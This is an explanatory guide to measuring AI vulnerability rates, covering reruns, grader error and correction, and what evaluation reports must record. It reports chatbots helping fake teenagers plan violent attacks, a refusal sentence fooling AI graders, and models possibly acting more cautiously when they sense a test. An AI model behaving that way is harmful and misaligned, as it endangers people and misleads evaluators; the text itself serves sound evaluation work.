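The between-prompt variance measures how much the chance of failure differs between prompts. The within-prompt variance measures how much the result for a single prompt changes between attempts. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the rate.

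For example, suppose Model X never fails on half of all possible prompts and fails 60% of the time on the other half. Its true rate is 30%. Each prompt's rate is 30 percentage points from that average, so the between-prompt variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The within-prompt variance is zero for the safe half and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the other half, so the average is 0.12.

| Test | Total attempts | Standard error |
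|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, once each | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 prompts, ten times each | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 200 prompts, once each | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 500 prompts, once each | 500 | 2.0 points |

Sending 50 prompts ten times each takes 500 attempts and gives a less precise rate than sending 200 prompts once each. Even an unlimited number of reruns would only bring the standard error for 50 prompts down to 4.2 points, because reruns shrink only one of the two terms in its formula. If the 50 prompts happen to include too many from the vulnerable half, sending them again won't correct the imbalance.

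An evaluator who sends 50 prompts ten times each may make the common mistake of treating the 500 answers as independent observations, and so report a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 4.5. Miller warns against this. The same problem arises when prompts are related, such as one request translated into ten languages. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

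Some people try to eliminate within-prompt variance by setting the temperature to zero. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that temperature. In the example, suppose each answer depends on a single choice between complying and refusing. At temperature zero, Model X would always comply with the prompts on which it used to fail 60% of the time, so its failure rate would rise from 30% to 50%. The standard error for 50 prompts would also rise, from 6.5 to 7.1 percentage points.

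Reruns also show whether a model fails consistently. Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models and described the results in the university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft federal guidance. They point out that developers can more easily repair a model that always fails on the same tasks than one with the same average that fails unpredictably. The NIST draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

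Repeating a test can also expose weaknesses that a single run misses. Chouldechova and colleagues found this with Llama 2 at a high temperature, and Nguyen and colleagues found it at an ordinary temperature. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests once each, their AI grader found no failures. When they sent each request 100 times, it found at least one failure on half of them. Some of those may be grading errors, since the grader judged 100 times as many answers, but the result is still a good reason to rerun at least part of a test before calling a model safe.

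### A perfect score and a ten-point gap

Two quick calculations will catch many overstatements.

A model that fails on all 50 prompts could have a true failure rate of about 93%, because a model with that rate would fail on all 50 roughly once in 40 such tests. Cisco published a rate of 100% from this result for DeepSeek R1 in 2025. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero whenever every result is the same, which wrongly implies that 50 prompts measured the rate exactly. Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which still works when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

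The other calculation is for gaps between models. Suppose Model X fails on 30 of 100 prompts and Model Y on 40 of 100. The difference is 10 points with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the 95% interval for Model Y's failure rate minus Model X's runs from about −3 to 23 points. Because that interval includes zero, the test doesn't show which model fails more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the evaluator would need about 350 prompts for each model.

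If she sent both models the same prompts, she can sometimes do better by comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose Model Y failed on 12 prompts that Model X passed, while Model X failed on only 2 that Model Y passed. Two equally vulnerable models would produce a split at least this lopsided only about once in 80 tests. If those numbers were 28 and 18, the totals could still be 40 and 30, but the difference could easily be chance. A reader who has only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference with its own standard error.

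Small gaps between models take much larger tests to detect. Under the assumptions in one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions, even when both models answer the same ones.

### These prompts or prompts like them?

The variance formula applies when the evaluator wants to generalise to prompts she didn't send. If she only wants to describe how Model X performs on her 50 prompts, she can leave out the between-prompt term, because it doesn't matter whether another 50 might have been easier or harder.

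*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) makes this distinction for tests of accuracy. It calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". These are two estimands, as described in the previous section, and vulnerability rates have the same two.

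In the Model X example, running each of the 50 prompts ten times cuts the standard error from 4.9 points to 1.5 for a claim about those prompts alone, but only from 6.5 to 4.5 for a claim about prompts like them. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. A headline such as "Model X is safer than Model Y" is a claim about the wider population, so it needs the larger interval.

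Even the larger interval assumes that the evaluator sampled her prompts fairly instead of making them up.

Keller and colleagues also propose using a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model. When they applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages did from the same data, but it relies on more assumptions, which an evaluator has to check. The method also separates the two kinds of variance. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning problems on which the models averaged about 83%. On problems about reading tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On problems about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain more from adding new questions to the first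 set and from rerunning the existing questions in the second.

### The worst of five

Reruns can also make a result less trustworthy, if the evaluator chooses which ones to publish.

Suppose an evaluator runs five independent tests of 50 new prompts each on a model whose true rate is 30%, and publishes only the highest rate. Each test has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the highest of five results is on average about 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so her published rate will average about 37.5%. The chance that at least one result is 40% or higher is more than one in three. A developer who published the lowest of five rates would report about 22.5% on average. Their published rates for the same model could therefore differ by 15 points even if neither of them invented or misgraded any answers.

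If she reruns the same 50 prompts, the rates she can choose from vary less, but the highest of five would still average nearly 36%. Suzuki accused the publisher of *Consumer Reports* of doing something similar by repeating a driving test until a Suzuki car tipped up.

An evaluator can unintentionally bias her results if she suspects a software fault and reruns the test when a rate looks too low, but accepts high rates. This can happen even if the fault is real. If she reruns the test once whenever the rate is below 30% and publishes the second result, she will report between 32% and 33% on average.

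Stopping at the first failure inflates estimates of how often a single attempt fails. If an evaluator keeps sending a prompt until it produces a failure and then divides failures by attempts, a prompt with a 30% chance of failing on each attempt will appear to fail about 52% of the time on average. Stopping early is fine for counting how many prompts fail at least once within K attempts, since later attempts can't change that count.

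Evaluators should fix the number of runs and the stopping rule before testing, then report every run. Scientists call a dated, public plan of this kind a preregistration. The plan should also define what makes a run invalid, such as server errors on more than a set number of prompts, and use the same definition for every model. If evaluators have to repeat a run, they should publish the discarded result and explain why they discarded it. They should calculate the headline rate from all valid runs combined and list the rate for each run beside it.

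An evaluator who preregisters a study can still investigate something strange she notices halfway through, as long as she tells readers that the investigation wasn't part of the plan. She can then test the finding on new prompts.

### Reruns on different days

Ten reruns in one afternoon will miss anything that changes overnight. A developer may update the model or its filters, and a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages. If a model's rate varies from day to day, the formula needs another term, the between-day variance divided by the number of days. Sending a thousand prompts on one day shrinks the other terms but doesn't reduce this one.

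In a trial that began in February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims just before publishing articles on those claims, and again afterwards. The trial tested accuracy and didn't produce vulnerability rates, but it shows how answers can change over time. The reporters recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots later corrected themselves, often citing the new articles, while others repeated the mistake. xAI's Grok corrected an error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

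For a larger project, the charity Full Fact asked the same questions every day for ten weeks. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, and staff assessed the answers by hand. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots put to an accuracy test") gives examples from the report. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, so anyone who tested them on only one day could have published either result.

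An evaluator who collects one answer a day will struggle to tell whether a chatbot has changed or was always inconsistent. A model with a constant 30% chance of giving the wrong year will also be right on some days and wrong on others. To tell the difference, the evaluator has to ask the same question several times each day. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, there is no reason to think the model changed overnight.

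Google's response to the earlier trial shows why a later retest can't settle a dispute about an earlier result. The company said it had retested the claims on the Gemini website after Full Fact got in touch, and that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Full Fact had used a developer channel and older versions of Gemini, so the retest wasn't a rerun. By then, some chatbots had also learned the right answers from Full Fact's articles. Both sides may have reported their results accurately.

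Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, which the charity published before its first report, commits it to asking the same questions daily and releasing the results in full. This makes it harder to publish only the results from bad days. A stricter plan would also specify the number of days in advance.

### What a small group can afford

One objection is that companies and government institutes can meet this standard more easily than a newsroom or two graduate students can. If only large organisations can meet it, the public will hear less from independent evaluators and more from developers testing their own products.

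The objection is strongest when people do the grading. A group that asks experts to read every answer, as Prakash and colleagues did, can't easily grade ten times as many. Good prompts are expensive too. But the most important advice here takes little effort to follow. Calculating an interval takes a minute, and writing a plan beforehand or publishing every run requires no extra attempts.

Nor does better precision always mean more attempts. In the example of Model X, about 100 prompts sent once each are as precise as 50 prompts sent ten times, for a fifth of the attempts. Reruns make more sense when new prompts are expensive. By a standard result from survey sampling, the best number of attempts per prompt is

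K = √[(cost of a new prompt ÷ cost of an attempt) × (within-prompt variance ÷ between-prompt variance)].

If writing and checking a prompt costs 12 times as much as sending it and grading the answer, the best K for Model X is √(12 × 0.12/0.09) = 4. If the two cost the same, the best K is about 1.

The evaluator can roughly estimate the two variances from a pilot, such as 20 prompts sent five times each (100 attempts). If nearly every prompt gets the same verdict all five times, she should use her remaining attempts on new prompts.

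A group that can't run enough prompts to rank two companies' models can still report a confirmed failure as proof that such a failure can happen, or publish a rough rate with a wide interval, provided the headline doesn't overstate the result. If one model fails 30 times and the other 40, an honest summary would be: "We sent 100 prompts to each model once, on one day. Both often failed, and our test was too small to show which is safer."

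## How can an evaluator know that the grader is right?

An evaluator can ask people to judge some of the answers that the grader judged, then compare the two sets of verdicts. The comparison gives the true positive rate, which is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of safe answers that it flags.

Suppose 500 of Model X's 1,000 answers are real failures. A grader with a true positive rate of 76% flags 380 of them. If its false positive rate is 16%, it also flags 80 of the 500 safe answers. The evaluator then publishes a rate of 46%, although the true rate is 50%. In general, she should expect

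measured rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Papers often describe a grader by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct. That isn't enough to predict the measured rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both truly fail half the time. The grader is 80% accurate on each, yet one model scores 46% and the other 60%. Only these error rates fit their figures:

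| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer who saw only the last row would choose Model X. But the 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader, so testing more prompts would make the gap look more certain without correcting it.

### Correcting the measured rate

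An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate).

For Model X this is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for Model Y it is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both come to 50%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it for failure rates, provided the grader's true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate. If the two are equal, the grader is as likely to flag a safe answer as a harmful one, so its verdicts are useless.

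The correction makes the result less precise, because dividing by 0.6 multiplies the standard error by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With 100 independent answers, the standard error is 5.0 points for Model X's measured rate and 8.3 points for its corrected rate.

Even 8.3 is too low, because it assumes that the evaluator knows the grader's error rates exactly. She has estimated them from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues add a term for the uncertainty in each:

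variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/a + r² × t(1 − t)/b]/(t − f)².

Here m is the measured rate, n the number of answers the grader marked, r the corrected rate, f the false positive rate and t the true positive rate. The labelled sample contains a safe answers and b real failures. With 50 of each for Model X, the standard error rises to 10.6 points. Running the grader on a million more answers would only bring it down to 6.6.

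She would do better to ignore this grader. If people read 100 randomly chosen answers and she publishes the rate they find, the standard error is 5.0 points. A better grader, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, would give a standard error of 3.0 points with the same 100 labels and 1,000 automatically graded answers. So it is usually best to grade a small test by hand, and correcting an automated grader's results is worthwhile if the grader is good and the test is large.

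### When failures are rare

False positives matter most for the safest models. Suppose the better grader marks answers from a model that truly fails 1% of the time. The measured rate will be about 5.9%, and five out of six flagged answers will be safe. A model that fails twice as often will score about 6.8%, so a reader would think the two were nearly equal.

Graders are improving, but their errors matter more as the models they grade improve and fail less often. A 5% false positive rate makes little difference when the true failure rate is 50%, but when the true rate is 1%, most flagged answers are false positives. Some tests avoid this problem because a program can check for the failure directly, for example by checking whether an agent sent a file. Where that isn't possible, people can read every flagged answer, which would be only about 59 out of 1,000 for the model with a 1% true rate.

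If the measured rate is lower than the grader's false positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. This can happen by chance, or because the evaluator estimated the grader's error rates on a different kind of answer than the ones being graded.

Best-of-K tests have a related problem, since every extra attempt gives the grader another chance to flag a harmless response. Suppose a model always refuses a prompt and the grader wrongly flags 1% of refusals. If the grader's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will record at least one failure in 100 attempts.

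A grader's false positives can change which attack appears to work best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, examined a method that tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request. In one comparison, this method had the highest measured success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers allowed for false positives. They advise collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first. An evaluator who publishes a best-of-K rate should also have a person confirm at least one real failure for each prompt counted.

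### The same answers, four different rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders on 596 answers from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and by majority vote about 45% were harmful. One grader was a classifier trained for HarmBench. The others were small general-purpose models with instructions for grading. Gao's figures imply the following rates:

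| Grader | True positive rate | False positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

An evaluator could therefore have published a vulnerability rate anywhere from 3% to 53% for the same answers, depending on the grader. The last grader missed 94% of the failures but still had an accuracy of 57%, because most of the answers were safe.

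Gao suggests a simpler correction: multiply the measured rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real failures. This works for the HarmBench classifier, whose 53% becomes 44%. But multiplying by precision can only lower a rate, so it doesn't help with missed failures, as Gao acknowledges. It turns Phi-3.5-mini's 36% into 29%, which is further from the truth. Precision also depends on how common failures are. If the HarmBench classifier kept the same error rates on a model that fails 5% of the time, its precision would fall from 84% to about 24%. An evaluator who still multiplied by 84% would report 17% instead of 5%.

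Gao also put a sentence of refusal at the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. The three general-purpose models then changed their verdicts to "safe" in 39% to 88% of cases, while the HarmBench classifier did so in under 1%. A chatbot that apologises and then complies could fool a general-purpose grader in the same way.

The study has one author and one dataset, which HarmBench's makers built to validate their own classifier. The largest general-purpose grader had only 7 billion parameters, and Gao didn't tune the instructions. The 6% shows the risk of using an untested grader, but larger models may do much better. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), three experts labelled 100 answers, and the published error rates imply that they judged 38 unsafe. GPT-4 flagged 36 answers, missing five unsafe ones and wrongly flagging three safe ones.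 A keyword rule also missed five, but it wrongly flagged 33 of the 62 safe answers, which produced a failure rate of 66%. A rule-based grader had also done poorly in *JailbreakBench* (2024), agreeing with the labels on only 56% of 200 examples.

A grader that does well on one set of answers may do badly on another. The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used 6,642 human labels, it was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of the time on a larger Google model's. The four graders tested in that study were, on average, only slightly better than chance.

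The coin-toss result needs a qualification. To save money, the researchers labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and left safe answers that had already fooled one machine. The graders would presumably do better on everything a model writes in an ordinary test. (The paper's counts of harmful and harmless answers also contradict the percentages printed beside them.)

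### Swapping the grader in a common tool

Many companies rely on the graders that come with a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends a model thousands of hostile prompts and reports a rate for each type of attack. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, a popular free scanner whose built-in graders are mostly keyword and pattern rules.

Researchers at Fujitsu ran 25 types of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 answers. They graded the same answers a second time with Grok 4.1, an xAI model. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers for 22 of the 25 attack types, on more than half for six, and on 97% for one.

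To find out which grader was better, Erez and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 check the answers in those 22 categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with the scanner's own graders 72% of the time and with Grok 89% of the time. Using Grok throughout would have added about $5 to the cost of a scan. But the built-in rules did better in four categories, so replacing every rule with an AI model would have made some results worse.

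These percentages measure agreement with another AI model, which might make the same mistakes as Grok. The only human check was by the first author, who labelled 200 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. The paper's claim that rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the grader is based on the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so a rate would move that far only if every disagreement went in the same direction.

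Evaluators still need people to check the grading, even when several AI graders vote. In this study, a majority vote of three AI graders was 88% accurate, slightly worse than Grok alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

### Errors that affect one company's model

An evaluator who compares named models should worry most about a grader that makes more mistakes on one model than on the others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case involving Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both their keyword rule and their GPT-4 grader often marked this model's safe responses as harmful because of their distinctive style. They rarely saw such mistakes with other models. If they had not noticed this, Claude 2.1 would have appeared more vulnerable than it was.

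A keyword rule can also favour one company. Failure-First, a small AI safety project, found that its rule gave vulnerability rates of 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and 4% for Claude. When an AI model graded the answers, the rates were 42% and 30%. The rule had counted Codex's helpful step-by-step answers as compliance with harmful requests, and had missed much of Claude's actual compliance.

For this reason, an evaluator can't measure the grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. If she applied Model X's error rates to Model Y's measured 60%, she would get (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%. The true rate is 50%, so the correction would make the comparison worse.

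Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored AI graders of exam answers by their true positive rate minus their false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology answers, one grader scored 0.38 for a model made by Alibaba and 0.09 for one made by Google. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. These were exam answers rather than safety tests, but the same arithmetic applies. Correcting for a score of 0.09 would multiply the standard error by about 11, so an evaluator should replace such a grader rather than correct its results.

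### A 100% result that didn't survive

Failure-First has published an account of a grading mistake it made. In March 2026 it was preparing a conference paper that reported a 100% success rate for one attack on DeepSeek-R1, counting both partial and full compliance. The grader was Qwen3 1.7B, a model small enough to run on a cheap desktop computer. Failure-First had chosen it for speed without checking it first.

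An audit then compared the grader's verdicts with known labels on 20 answers, and the grader was right on three. In 14 of its 17 mistakes, it labeled a clear refusal, a reply to a harmless question or nonsense as partial compliance. Nobody had noticed the errors because the grader always returned a valid label in the correct format.

After regrading 20 answers from the attack, Failure-First lowered the 100% in the draft paper to 85%. The rate for full compliance alone rose from 30% to 65%, because the grader had also marked many fully harmful answers as partial. Overuse of the partial label had caused both errors.

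Failure-First published this account itself. Its only human member is Adrian Wedd, and its other named staff, including the "Amy" it credits with the audit, are sessions of an AI coding agent. Another very small model regraded six of the 20 answers, and according to an internal report, the project hadn't yet completed the human labelling it considered necessary. The case is therefore good evidence that a striking number from a bad grader can nearly end up in a paper, but it only weakly supports 85% as the right number.

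Failure-First now requires a grader to score at least 70% on 20 or more labelled examples. This would have caught Qwen3 1.7B, but the requirement is weak. A grader that gets 14 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy of anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The imaginary grader that scored two equally vulnerable models at 46% and 60% was 80% accurate on both.

### Checking a grader before publication

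The evaluator should start by writing down what counts as a failure, because labellers who have to guess will make different choices. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-level scale: outright refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The last three levels counted as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked, because the researchers wanted to measure willingness to comply. It is also reasonable to measure danger instead, but the evaluator would then need to exclude useless instructions.

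She then needs human labels for answers from every model she intends to name. If she uses several kinds of attack, the sample should include answers to each, since a grader may be more accurate on some than on others. The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the grader labelled it. A few practice examples with known labels will show whether they understand the criterion.

The sample should include answers the grader passed as well as ones it flagged. In the Model X example, the grader flagged 460 of 1,000 answers. If people read 100 of those and 100 of the other 540, they should find about 83 real failures in the flagged group and 22 in the other. The estimated true rate is 0.46 × 0.83 + 0.54 × 0.22, or 50%. This estimate needs no separate correction for the grader's errors, and the evaluator can calculate the grader's two error rates from the same labels by weighting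 each group by its size. If the evaluator had checked only the flagged answers, she would have found the false alarms but none of the missed failures, and would have published 38%.

Missed failures are hard to count when a model rarely fails. If people read 100 unflagged answers and find no failures, the grader could still be missing failures in 3% of all unflagged answers, which may be more than the published rate. Reading more answers helps. The evaluator can also add known failures to the answers being graded and check whether the grader flags them, although failures from other models may be easier to spot than this model's own.

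At least two people should label each answer in the sample independently. The evaluator should then publish the grader's true and false positive rates for each model, the number of labels used to calculate them, and both the measured and corrected vulnerability rates. A single accuracy figure for the whole study would hide differences in grader error between models, which can distort the comparison.

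Finally, a person should read every borderline answer in the test, including those outside the sample. An answer is borderline if it partly complies, scores near the grader's cut-off, or gets different verdicts from two graders. The rule for choosing these answers has to be the same for every model. If people overturn some of the grader's verdicts, the evaluator should publish error rates for the final verdicts.

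### When the labellers disagree

Two people can agree often without judging well. If each flags a random 5% of answers, they will agree about 90% of the time, mostly on answers that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring agreement from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, perfect agreement. It becomes uninformative when almost every answer has the same label, and Gao left it out for that reason. The evaluator can avoid the problem by publishing how many answers both people flagged, how many neither flagged, and how many only one flagged.

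The evaluator should then find out why her labellers disagreed. Some disagreements are mistakes. Gao added harmless text to 80 harmful answers, and two of his labellers disagreed on five of them. In two of those cases, an opening refusal had misled one labeller, as it had misled the AI graders. A third reader can settle such cases using a rule the evaluator wrote in advance. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that she has such a rule or that her labellers never disagree.

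Other disagreements mean the criterion is unclear. Erez and colleagues found that no grader agreed with GPT-5.2 on more than 63% of answers in a category about controversial topics. They suggest that when every grader does badly, the definition of success may be ambiguous, and the evaluator may need to rewrite or drop that part of the test. If she rewrites the criterion, people have to relabel the whole sample for every model, because relabelling only the disputed answers would apply two standards in the same study.

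Labellers sometimes understand the criterion and still disagree about what is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues mention stereotyping and hate speech as subjects on which people's views differ. A majority vote gives a two-to-one verdict the same label as a unanimous one. It is more honest to calculate the rate twice, counting the disputed answers first as safe and then as failures.

Suppose people label 100 answers from each model. They agree that Model X failed 26 times and disagree about another 12 answers. For Model Y, they agree on 30 failures and disagree about four answers. If all the disputed answers are harmless, Model X is safer, with a failure rate of 26% compared with 30% for Model Y. If they are all harmful, Model Y is safer, with 34% compared with 38%. The evaluator can publish all four figures, but she has no grounds for saying which model is safer.

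## Which system was tested, and what must the report record?

Test results apply only to the system that produced the answers, and a product name doesn't identify that system. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, "just a ChatGPT wrapper", meaning that Snapchat built its own product around OpenAI's technology. Yet when the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks, My AI refused more than half the time, while ChatGPT helped more than half the time. The two products may have used different OpenAI models, or Snapchat may have added stricter instructions or filters. If a report names only "ChatGPT", readers can't tell which model, instructions or filters were tested.

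### What can differ behind one name

Developers often replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. Programmers can usually request a dated version, but website visitors get whichever version the company is offering that day. Suppose Model X fails on 40% of prompts before an update and 20% afterwards. An evaluator who sends half her prompts before the update and half after will publish a rate of about 30%, which describes neither version.

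The access route can also affect the vulnerability rate. On its website, a developer may add its own instructions, extra filters, web search, or notes saved from the user's earlier conversations. A programming interface usually adds less to the model. The website's filters probably lower the vulnerability rate, but its extra features could raise it. Full Fact and Google disagreed about Gemini's mistakes after testing it by different routes.

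Anyone can download an open model such as Meta's Llama, so several companies may sell access to the same one. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's 2026 guide for outside evaluators, nine countries and the European Union warn that the same model may have "materially different capabilities" depending on who hosts it. For example, hosts may limit how much of a conversation the model can read. A user might say he wants revenge on his classmates and later ask for a map of the school. If the model can no longer read the first message when he asks for the map, it has less reason to refuse.

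Hosts also compress models to save money, by rounding the parameters (the numbers learned in training) to fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but 35 gigabytes at four bits. Rounding changes the model's calculations, so it may comply with a request it had narrowly refused, or refuse one it had narrowly accepted. Heavy compression can also make a model less competent, which would lower the vulnerability rate if only usable help counts as a failure. The overall effect on the rate is hard to predict, so an evaluator who tests a compressed copy should say so beside the developer's name.

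A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. These can include avoiding a subject, which lowers the rate for that subject, or playing a character who enjoys breaking rules. The testers from CNN and the Center used only one character, from a Japanese comic, to test Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. Another character might have given quite different answers.

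Many models can reason before answering, and the user or developer sets how much. More reasoning may help a model notice an attack, as Opus 4.5's better results with extended thinking suggest. But a model that complies may write a better plan if it reasons for longer, so the effect on the vulnerability rate depends partly on what the grader counts.

A chatbot that can search the web may find a politician's office address that it would otherwise have to guess, but tools also give a model more ways to fail. An agent that reads web pages and emails, for example, is exposed to prompt injections. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but often failed when it operated a graphical interface.

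Evaluators sometimes test a model without its filters. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without some of the filters that apply to ordinary users. This is a sensible way to find out how well a model's own training prevents harmful answers and what might happen if somebody got past the filters, but it can't show how often the public would receive a harmful answer.

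Turning off the filters can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose Model X complies with 20% of forbidden requests and its filter blocks three quarters of the harmful answers, so users receive harmful answers to 5% of the requests. Model Y complies with only 10%, but its filter blocks just a quarter of the harmful answers, so users receive harmful answers to 7.5%. Model X is therefore worse only when the filters are off. Outside evaluators can rarely switch off a commercial developer's filters, and they often can't tell whether the model or a filter refused.

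### Whose account is it?

A user's stated age can decide which safeguards apply. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) describes as a default, safer mode for users under 18. A teenager and an adult who type the same request may therefore get different answers, so an evaluator who tests only with an adult account will learn little about the teenager's risk.

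Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT's new mode for teens and called it an "unacceptable risk". According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI replied that the tests didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work. To judge that objection, an outsider would need to know each test account's stated age and parental settings, and whether the teen safeguards were active.

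Evaluators can't always give every product the same kind of account. Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* describes an earlier assessment by Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, in which the testers used teen accounts and turned on parental controls where they could. Anthropic offered neither, because its terms exclude users under 18.

The age of the account may also matter. A new account has no saved memories, and the developer may already have warned or restricted an old one after repeated requests for forbidden content. Country can matter because developers adapt their products to local laws and release features in some places before others. If a stricter filter is active in only one country, the same model will have a lower vulnerability rate there.

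The length of the conversation can also change the result. In the tests Futurism describes, the chatbots handled brief, explicit mentions of suicide or self-harm fairly well but did much worse in long conversations. A test that sends only single messages could miss those failures. A model may also behave differently in a test than with a real user, so the Network advises evaluators to report any answer in which the model mentions that it may be in a test. If signs of a test make the model more cautious, artificial-looking prompts will make it seem safer than it is.

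### Ten chatbots in late 2025

Many of these problems arose in the tests that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published in March 2026. The testers posed as two troubled teenagers, Daniel in the United States and Liam in Ireland. According to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian version of CNN's article, they asked four questions in each conversation. The first question suggested a disturbed state of mind, the second was about past violence, and the last two were about a target and a weapon. The testers scored only the answers to the last two.

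The testers used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that nine were set in the United States and nine in Ireland. The testers ran each scenario twice on each of ten chatbots, with two scored questions per conversation. This produced 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot.

The table combines the results from Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* and Gizmodo's article, and adds the companies' replies to CNN.

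| Chatbot | Result | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of answers | Disputed the method without explaining why |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% | Had taken steps to fix the problem |
| ChatGPT | Helped in more than half | Had since introduced a new model |
| Gemini | Helped in more than half | Had since introduced a new model |
| Copilot | Helped in more than half | Had since added safety measures |
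| Character.AI | Helped in more than half | Tells users that its characters are fictional |
| Replika | Helped in more than half | Is only for adults |
| DeepSeek | Helped in more than half | Did not reply |
| My AI | Refused in more than half | Regularly updates its safeguards |
| Claude | Refused in 68% (49 of 72) | Regularly updates its safeguards |

Chance can't explain the gap between Perplexity and Claude, but Claude's refusal rate is still imprecise. If all 72 answers were independent, its 95% interval would be about 57% to 78%. The real uncertainty is greater because four of the answers came from each scenario. According to Security Management, Claude also discouraged users in 76% of answers, which is more often than it refused, so it must sometimes have discouraged a user without refusing.

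It is less clear what kind of account the testers used on each product. Engadget reports that they posed as 13-year-old boys, but Claude and Replika are officially for adults, so the testers couldn't have used an official child account on every product. A parent who compares the ten results may be comparing one product's child safeguards with the safeguards of a product intended for adults.

The tests also don't isolate the effect of country. Gizmodo reports that chatbots gave US accounts helpful answers 76% of the time and refused 20% of the time. A different figure for the Irish accounts wouldn't show that location mattered, because the scenarios differed too. To measure the effect of location, the testers would have had to send the same requests from both countries.

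Some chatbots began to answer, then deleted the text and refused. The testers often saved the first version and scored it as help if it contained usable information. This is reasonable because a real attacker could have saved it too, but the rate then depends on how quickly the tester took a screenshot. Someone who copied only the finished conversation would have recorded a refusal, and someone who used an API might never have seen the deletion.

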